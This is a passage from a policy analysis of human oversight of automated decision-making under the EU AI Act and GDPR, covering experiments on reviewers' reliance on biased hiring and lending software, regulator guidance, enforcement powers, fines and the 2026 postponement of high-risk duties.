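The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested this assumption in an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

In February 2023 the team recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

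The team used the results to train software that predicted how well an applicant would do. A fair version considered age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. A discriminatory version also considered gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, each professional chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Of these professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 saw grades from the fair version and 477 saw grades from the discriminatory version. The team told those who saw grades which version they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

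The professionals mostly ignored the software. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. They followed the fair version no more often than the discriminatory one, and they rated the two as equally fair. The warning therefore seems to have made little difference, which is a bad sign for Article 14 because it relies on making overseers aware of automation bias.

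The software's bias still influenced the professionals' choices. Those who worked without the software tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair version removed the preference for women. According to the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the discriminatory version turned it into a preference for men. The longer report is less consistent on this point, and its detailed results show a clear reversal only among male professionals. The discriminatory version also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, while the fair version did not stop German professionals from preferring Germans.

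The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with the software as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion (the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement) rather than automation bias. The JRC's statement that people were "equally likely" to follow either version doesn't mean that they obeyed both.

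Nor did ignoring the software improve the results.

| Average result | Working alone | Shown the fair version | Shown the discriminatory version | If they had always followed the fair version | If they had always followed the discriminatory version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: correct sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |

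The professionals who worked alone did no better than chance. The comparison probably overstates the software's performance, because the team trained and tested it on the same 528 applicants.

The experiment also tested a narrow kind of review. The professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, all of which the discriminatory version also used, so they couldn't find an error by reading a reference or calling someone. They were paid for picking strong performers, not for being fair. A recruiter with the whole application and clear instructions to look for discrimination might do better.

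### What the professionals said

The team later interviewed 13 of the experiment's volunteers, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, explaining, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

The interviewees thought they were better than software at judging how an applicant's characteristics fitted together, and doubted it could assess an interview. They wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well, and asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation. Most didn't know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI.

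The answers of thirteen volunteers can't explain the choices of 1,411 people, and nobody in the experiment had an employer's instructions to follow. The answers are better evidence of what might happen at work, where a reviewer who believes the company prefers a certain kind of applicant may see no error to correct.

### When a reviewer improves the result

Later research has found that people improve on software under some conditions. Wilson and colleagues report that Vaccaro and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the people and improve it where the AI was not.

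That average is a hard test for human oversight. If a reviewer improves a poor system but the combination still does worse than an expert working alone, the survey counts it as a failure, even though the people affected are better off than with the software alone. The more useful finding is that reviewers help when they are good at the task themselves. The JRC's professionals chose no better than chance, so they had little to contribute.

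A reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall could still be useful if they catch rare but serious mistakes, such as a file that mixes up two people with the same name. But they would have to leave most of the other results alone, and the JRC's professionals did the opposite.

A reviewer's prior knowledge also matters. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Jussupow and colleagues (2021), who found that only people aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on gender-biased software.

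Even experts can fail to correct the machine's mistakes. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. The radiologists trusted the software too much, while the JRC's professionals largely disregarded it.

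This research supports Green's criticism of laws that require a human reviewer without any check on whether the reviewer helps, though some reviewers do help. It also shows that a reviewer can constantly disagree with the software and still discriminate, a problem that a warning against rubber-stamping would not address.

### The human who takes the blame

Green's other criticism was that a human reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and note that the law can encourage it. For example, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that one did.

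A human reviewer may take the blame when something goes wrong. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators also criticised Uber, because its system did little to make sure she was paying attention. The driver made a mistake, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely seemed to require intervention, and people's attention tends to fade in such jobs.

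Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" system sent people demands to repay welfare benefits after comparing their tax records with the income they had reported. Staff were formally responsible for checking the demands, but management set targets for the number issued, and many employees approved them without a proper review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses the case to argue that reviewers must be motivated to protect the people affected, and that their organisation can discourage them from doing so.

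Corrêa's *Better together* cites a claim in the literature that human oversight supports accountability by assigning it to a person. This works only if that person had a fair chance to prevent the mistake, since otherwise the organisation is just shifting blame to someone junior.

Defenders of oversight reply that people can review software well if the organisation makes it possible. The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to act and suitable intentions. It also describes ways to keep reviewers alert. Airport security systems, for example, insert fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tell the screener at once whether they missed one. Showing reviewers real failures during training can also reduce automation bias.

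Laux (2023) proposes designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes be mistaken or biased. An organisation would have to justify using the system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several of them in decisions and publish tests of whether their oversight works. People affected could challenge it in court.

This reply answers the claim that oversight can't work, but much of Green's argument still stands, because the organisation can no longer point to the reviewer as proof of safety and has to show that the review works. That is easier at an airport, where everyone agrees whether an image contains a weapon, than in recruitment, where two competent people may disagree about the same applicant. Careful review also takes time, and organisations often buy the software to save time.

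### The Dutch guidance of July 2025

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention*. The authority tried to turn "meaningful" into questions that an organisation could answer. It based the draft on the regulators' earlier guidelines, research, court decisions and its staff's experience, and also drew on Article 14 of the AI Act.

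The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens announced its finished guidance in July, in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Although the guidance uses the word "intervention", it concerns meaningful human involvement before a decision takes effect. Its questions and examples cover people, technology and design, process, and governance.

The authority summarised what respondents had wanted in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), which follows the same order.

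Reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Respondents wanted to know which kinds of data people judge better than algorithms. Some thought meaningful involvement was impossible if nobody could explain the algorithm or its data in terms the reviewer understood.

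An unclear system can stop a reviewer from noticing a mistake. Respondents supported showing on screen the reasoning behind a result, and wanted reviewers to be able to correct or delete data. They suggested control questions and mixed results to keep the work from becoming routine. They also warned of selective automation bias, in which a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group of people but uses their own judgement for another.

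The authority warns that time pressure can affect the outcome. Some respondents wanted a person to take part before the algorithm produced a final decision for approval. One recommended writing down what a reviewer should do when in doubt about a result.

Respondents wanted large organisations to make a senior person responsible for the whole process, and to train managers as well as reviewers. They suggested giving reviewers a way to record disagreements with the algorithm. They also asked whether an organisation that buys software can demand changes from its developer.

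Several respondents asked how to avoid making the reviewer responsible for the entire process. Some warned, much as Green had, that a reviewer's presence can legitimise a system while making it harder to hold anyone accountable. Others wanted the authority to clarify the guidance's legal status and define a "decision" and a "significant" effect. The guidance settles neither definition, although the authority promised to work on what counts as "significant".

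The authority describes the guidance as practical help and education. Its questions make it harder for an organisation to claim that it never thought about time pressure or a confusing screen, and inspectors can use them to decide what to check. But an organisation could answer every question well in writing and still have reviewers who miss most of the errors.

### Twelve assumptions that the EDPS rejects

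In its paper of 23 September 2025, the EDPS rejects twelve assumptions that could lead an organisation or legislator to expect too much of human oversight. The paper offers no legal interpretation.

| Assumption | The EDPS's objection or example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for | Damaged or missing road signs can confuse a self-driving car |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise them, or may have no way of passing them on |
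| Automation doesn't affect human judgement | A recommendation can narrow the options people consider |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, could depart from a reoffending score but frequently followed it |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group on the United Kingdom's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change how the regulator applied it |
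| People and machines work better together | They can combine human slowness and bias with the machine's inflexibility |
| Overseers have suitable controls | Controls may be slow, unclear or designed to favour automation |
| Explanations improve oversight | Among 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong recommendations led to worse treatment choices |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's cancer-treatment software |
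| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country reportedly had too little training to interpret a domestic violence score |
| Overseers are able to do it | People struggle to take over suddenly in an emergency |
| Overseers have the right intentions | Pressure to save time or increase profits can influence them |

The fourth objection has the most direct consequences for Article 22. When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to apply effective oversight.

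The examples show that each assumption can be wrong, but not how often it is. The EDPS mostly chose known failures. Several involve vehicles or aircraft, where a person may have only seconds to react, whereas a benefits officer usually has longer. The EDPS also calls the JRC's study a field experiment, although the professionals took part online and chose between people who had done arithmetic tasks.

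### Evidence an inspector could ask for

Neither the Dutch guidance nor the EDPS's paper sets a pass mark. An inspector could ask for several kinds of evidence, but none is enough on its own.

**Time per case** is easy to obtain if the software keeps logs. It is more useful for detecting sham reviews than for confirming real ones. A reviewer who confirms a complex refusal in four seconds can't have read the file, but one who takes ten minutes may not have read it either. If the regulator set a minimum time, the company could hide the confirmation button until that time had passed, without anyone reading more.

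The override rate alone is not enough to tell careful reviewers from passive ones, as the Polish job centres showed. The EDPS cites an equally ambiguous figure from Spain, where an audit found that police officers followed a domestic violence risk system in 95 per cent of cases. A high override rate isn't proof of good review either, since professionals in the JRC's experiment often rejected the software's advice without making better or fairer choices.

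An inspector could learn more by asking whom the overrides helped. If reviewers reinstate 8 per cent of the men the software rejected but only 2 per cent of the women, the company should have to explain the difference. The difference might have a legitimate reason, such as missing qualifications, and in a small company it could be chance.

**Seeded errors** test the reviewer more directly. The company or inspector plants cases with known mistakes and counts how many the reviewer catches. The cases should be fictional, so that nobody loses a job or loan if the reviewer misses one. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If someone catches 16 of 20 errors, or 80 per cent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 74 to 85 per cent.

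Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases, or become more careful when they expect a test. A wrong date of birth is much easier to plant than a subtle bias, which may be visible only across hundreds of decisions. A partial solution would be to plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality and see whether the reviewer treats them alike.

Job descriptions and internal rules set out reviewers' authority to depart from the output, but may not describe what happens in practice. According to the EDPS, some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides. An inspector should therefore also look at performance targets and at what happened to employees who disagreed with the software. A log of disagreements helps, although an empty one could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to object.

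If a reviewer records a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation, an inspector can check how often the judgement changes afterwards, which can show how much the software influences the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests this order to reduce automation bias. But it takes longer, and a reviewer who knows that the software's answer is coming may not put much effort into the first judgement.

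Interviews with reviewers can reveal pressure from managers or confusion about the rules, but they are poor evidence of how much reviewers rely on the software. In the JRC's experiment, the professionals who said they had relied on it were no more likely than the others to have followed its recommendations.

The outcomes after review matter most to the people affected. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend testing the final decisions for discrimination, because a fair system can still produce unfair results when people change its recommendations. This test requires information such as applicants' nationality, which the company may not have or may not be allowed to use freely. It also won't reveal individual mistakes.

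## Who can enforce Article 14

Market surveillance authorities will usually enforce Article 14, but they can't do so before December 2027. Suppose that in 2028 a vendor launches recruitment software whose screen shows only each applicant's rank and a button to confirm the rejection. This probably breaches Article 14, but the vendor itself is the first to assess whether the screen complies.

### The provider checks its own system

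Article 14 sets out what a high-risk system must allow people to do, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting that requirement. The provider must ensure that the system meets all the Act's design requirements, carry out a conformity assessment before selling it, and correct it if it later turns out not to comply.

Vendors of recruitment software carry out this assessment themselves. Their staff check the design and technical documentation against the requirements and review the company's quality management. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. If the staff decide that a rank and a button provide enough human oversight, the vendor can put the software on sale.

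Most other uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and decisions on benefits, follow the same procedure. According to a recital in the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only the biometric systems in that annex currently involve outside assessors, known as notified bodies.

Self-assessment is quick and cheap, and an outside engineer may not be better at judging whether a busy recruiter can resist deferring to a ranking. But the vendor has an obvious interest in finding that its product complies. It could test the screen by planting errors and checking whether real recruiters catch them. This would be much better evidence than the vendor's own opinion, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require it.

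AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that product law already requires, with the AI Act's requirements added. Where product law lets a manufacturer do without a notified body, the manufacturer can still do so if it has applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's design requirements.

The 2026 amendments largely removed machinery from this enforcement system, although machinery law was one of the models for Article 14. They moved machines to a list of products to which the article does not directly apply. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

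### The unfinished standard on human oversight

A provider can make its self-assessment harder to challenge by following a harmonised standard, a voluntary technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still find that the system breaks the law, but only if it rebuts the presumption.

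If a standard required the screen to show the main reasons for each rank, the vendor would know what to build and the inspector what to check. The standard on human oversight was still a draft in autumn 2026.

The plan for the human oversight standard has changed more than once. According to the Serbian standards institute ISS, a single document was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and its comment period closed in November 2024. By March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed a separate part on transparency and human oversight. The present draft, prEN 18229-3, covers only human oversight. The German standards institute DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

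The draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI in any sector. DIN says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which the AI Act calls providers. It may therefore improve the interface a vendor supplies, but it is unlikely to determine how much time an employer gives a recruiter for each application. Because it has to cover recruitment software, power grids and face recognition, it will probably also be fairly general. To check this, readers have to buy the draft, which DIN lists from €105.20.

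The standards bodies still have to deal with the comments, and the Commission has to publish the reference. If they have not finished by December 2027, providers must still comply, but without the presumption of conformity. The Commission could instead adopt common specifications, its own technical rules with the same legal effect as the standards. If neither the standards nor common specifications are available, providers of biometric systems must have a notified body assess those systems.

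### Inspections, orders and fines

Once the software is on sale, a market surveillance authority can demand documents, inspect premises and open an investigation without waiting for a complaint. It can examine the data used to train the system and, under stricter conditions, the source code. If it finds that recruiters can't properly question the software's rankings, it can order the vendor to change the interface. If the vendor doesn't, the authority can restrict sales or take the software off the market.

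Such an order would protect future applicants at every employer that uses the software. A ruling under Article 22 of the GDPR usually concerns one company's decisions, so other companies can keep using the same software.

The authority can also fine a provider that breaches Article 16, whose obligations include compliance with Article 14. Article 99 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to an employer that breaches Article 26, for example by assigning oversight to an untrained recruiter.

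For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large for that category. The difference from the GDPR is therefore modest for large companies but very large for small ones.

| Worldwide annual turnover | Maximum for breaching Article 14 of the AI Act | Maximum for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR |
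|---|---|---|
| €5 million (small company) | €150,000 | €20 million |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million | €20 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €400 million |

The first row exaggerates the practical difference, because GDPR fines must be proportionate and no data protection authority could reasonably fine a company four times its turnover. The amendment still cut the maximum for the mid-cap in the second row from €15 million to €3 million. A small vendor would probably fear the fine less than losing the right to sell its only product.

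### Which authority is responsible

The AI Act doesn't assign all high-risk systems to one regulator.

| System | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment software from an ordinary vendor | The market surveillance authority chosen by the member state |
| A bank's credit scoring | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| Systems for policing, migration, border control, courts and elections | The data protection authority, or another body with comparable independence |
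| Systems used by EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| A system built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group | The Commission's AI Office, with exceptions for areas such as policing, banking and courts |
| A system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |

A data protection authority can therefore also be the market surveillance authority, and it has the strongest claim to that role where the state uses AI against individuals. A country may also give it wider duties. Spain's data protection authority was preparing to take on new powers under the AI Act during 2026, according to *AEPD 2025*, a summary of the authority's annual report by the consultancy BDO.

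The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office much of its role. It can enter business premises, question staff and order a company to explain its system. If a company defies its orders, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It can also close a case by making the company's promises binding.

The AI Office's responsibility covers deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If an AI company sells a recruitment tool based on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office examines the tool's design, while a national authority deals with the employer using it. This could make blame hard to assign. The vendor may say that the recruiter had the necessary information but no time to read it, while the employer may reply that the screen was so poor that more time wouldn't have helped. The national authority can ask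 the AI Office to look into the vendor, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation that companies keep under the AI Act if they need it for their own work. An equality body might use this power when investigating discrimination in recruitment. Since the 2026 amendments, these bodies request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents aren't enough to establish a violation, the bodies can ask for a technical test of the system. Article 77 doesn't let them order changes to the software, but they can use the information they obtain to act under their own laws.

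Having to go through another regulator worried the data protection authorities. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asked legislators to protect their independence and powers, according to a Czech press release in Parlamentní listy, *EDPB a EDPS podporují zefektivnění provádění aktu o umělé inteligenci*. The final text does so, and data protection authorities keep any power they already have under the GDPR to demand documents directly from a company.

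### What a rejected applicant can do

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has breached the AI Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision on it.

Article 86 gives a job applicant the right to have the employer explain what role an AI system played in a decision about her and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter click "confirm".

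Article 86 offers only an explanation, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. The applicant can't demand that someone oversee the software, and she can't use Article 14 or Article 86 to have a person reconsider her application.

| What the person wants | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator's attention | Complaint to a market surveillance authority, which takes it into account | Complaint to a data protection authority, which must handle it and report on its progress or outcome within three months |
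| Court action against an inactive regulator | No express right | Yes |
| Court action against the company | No express right | Yes |
| Compensation | No express right | Yes, including for non-material harm |
| An explanation | From the deployer, even if a human made the decision | From the controller, mainly for solely automated decisions |
| Human review of the decision | No | Yes, where the contract or consent exception applies |

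People have used most of these GDPR rights in the disputes over credit scores and driver accounts. OQ sued the regulator that had rejected her complaint, two Bavarian courts ordered SCHUFA to pay damages, and drivers' complaints led to the fine against Uber. Individuals had the right to start each of these cases, though the results often took years.

The GDPR remedies don't fully make up for the gaps in the AI Act, because they require a breach of the GDPR. Suppose a recruiter reads an application carefully but rejects it because a badly designed screen presented a low-confidence guess as a fact. A human made the decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply. The applicant might have a claim under another GDPR rule, such as the one on accuracy, or under national discrimination law, but the AI Act gives her no claim against the vendor that designed the screen.

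Consumer organisations can enforce the AI Act in court through representative actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of a group of consumers. This might help people who were refused a bank loan, but probably not job applicants, who are not normally acting as consumers.

### The postponement of 2026

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

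The European Union said it postponed the date because the standards, guidance, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements that companies needed were late. According to the recitals, these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected and would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original date. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the Council had accepted the same reasons when it confirmed a compromise in May.

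In their joint opinion, the data protection authorities accepted that there were objective reasons for a delay but worried about its effect on fundamental rights and legal certainty. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency, according to a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion On Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026).

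The case for delay is stronger for some parts of Article 14 than for others. Providers can add a stop button or explain what a score means without a European standard, but without one they will find it much harder to predict how a regulator will judge whether oversight is "effective". Legislators could have delayed only the parts where a standard matters most, though companies would then have had to redesign their software twice. They postponed the whole article, along with the employer's duty to assign competent overseers, even though the missing standard is intended mainly for providers.

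The new date also determines which systems are exempt from the duties. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before that date must meet the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, the exemption covers every unit of a type and model if the vendor lawfully sold one before that date. A vendor that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore sell the unchanged version to new customers in 2029 without meeting Article 14. Read literally, the exemption also covers employers that use the software. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030.

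Vendors update most software often, so many products should lose this exemption fairly soon. But the exemption gives vendors a reason to describe updates as minor or to put off larger ones. A vendor might keep a poor oversight screen because redesigning it could bring the whole system under the Act.

The postponement doesn't formally cover the complaint and explanation rights in Articles 85 and 86. But until December 2027, nobody can breach Article 14, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply either, so an applicant would struggle to use Article 86 before then.

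### The Spanish warning

Data protection authorities can already act against recruitment software, and Spain's, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), has done so before a company started using it. The company planned to introduce an AI tool to analyse CVs and score and rank applications. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the company told the AEPD that a human would always make the final decision on recruitment or promotion, that the tool did not analyse sensitive characteristics and underwent periodic audits, and that its corporate group was still evaluating the tool.

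The AEPD issued a warning anyway. Under the GDPR, a warning is a preventive measure against planned processing that might break the law, so the AEPD didn't have to be certain of a breach. It told the company to build safeguards into every stage, from choosing the tool to configuring it, and to assess the risks to applicants and employees. The company also had to tell applicants and employees what role the tool played. The person making the decision had to be able to examine the score critically and reach an independent conclusion.

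This warning comes close to what Article 14 is meant to achieve, because the AEPD acted before the tool could affect anyone. A warning also avoids the difficulty the Austrian authority faced when it banned the job-seeker tool and then had to defend in court its prediction that advisers would follow the scores. But a warning is weaker than a ban, because the company may still go ahead, and the AEPD will learn whether recruiters reach their own conclusions only if it checks later.

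On 7 October 2026 the AEPD published guidance that applied the same reasoning to workplace algorithms in general. A Spanish company remains responsible for a tool even if its corporate group developed it centrally. Audits must be documented and verifiable, so it isn't enough for the company to state that it reviews the tool periodically. Even if the company leaves out sensitive characteristics, it must look for proxies, meaning data that indirectly reveal them, such as a postcode that may suggest someone's ethnic origin.

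The guidance also addresses a Spanish decree, in force since 5 October, that requires employers to tell employees in writing if they use algorithmic or automated decision-making systems. If these systems help decide working conditions, the employer must explain their criteria and rules. The fine for not providing this information is only €70 to €750, so the GDPR still poses the larger risk for employers. The GDPR also protects job applicants, whom the decree doesn't require employers to inform.

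### The coordinated action on recruitment in 2027

The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decision-making in recruitment for its next coordinated action, in which national authorities examine the same subject in parallel. It made the choice on 10 November 2026, according to CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD*, and announced it the next day. The action will cover automated tools for screening candidates, including those that use AI, and will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access.

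The authorities will start during 2027, so some may question employers about screening software before the AI Act's duties for it begin that December. To find out whether Article 22 applies, they will have to ask what recruiters do with the software's results. The answers could also help the market surveillance authorities that later enforce Articles 14 and 26.

Participation is voluntary, and the announcement did not say which countries would join. The announced focus also leaves out human decisions distorted by a misleading screen, so an authority that keeps to it would have little reason to examine the software behind those decisions.

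### Guidance on using the two laws together

The Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, but the expected date has moved several times. In late 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) thought they should be ready by early 2026 (Andrews, 2025, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS said only that the guidelines would come later that year.

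In March an EU official said the guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact would not wait for the amendments to the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). The Commission wanted to consult the public on a draft with practical examples in the following months. The draft had not appeared by June, when IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the final version might follow by the end of the year (*A view from Brussels*, 2026). The amended AI Act separately calls for Commission guidelines on its design requirements, including Article 14, and on the duties of deployers.

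Until these appear, companies have to rely on narrower or unofficial help. The Dutch guidance on meaningful human involvement draws on both laws but is not binding. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, maps the overlaps between the two laws and finds some tension and inconsistency, which she links to their different purposes.

The National Law Review advises employers preparing for both laws that a nominal review is unlikely to be enough under the GDPR and that oversight under the AI Act must also be substantive. This advice does not settle the harder case of an overseer who carefully checks only a sample of applications, which may satisfy Article 14 but not Article 22 of the GDPR.
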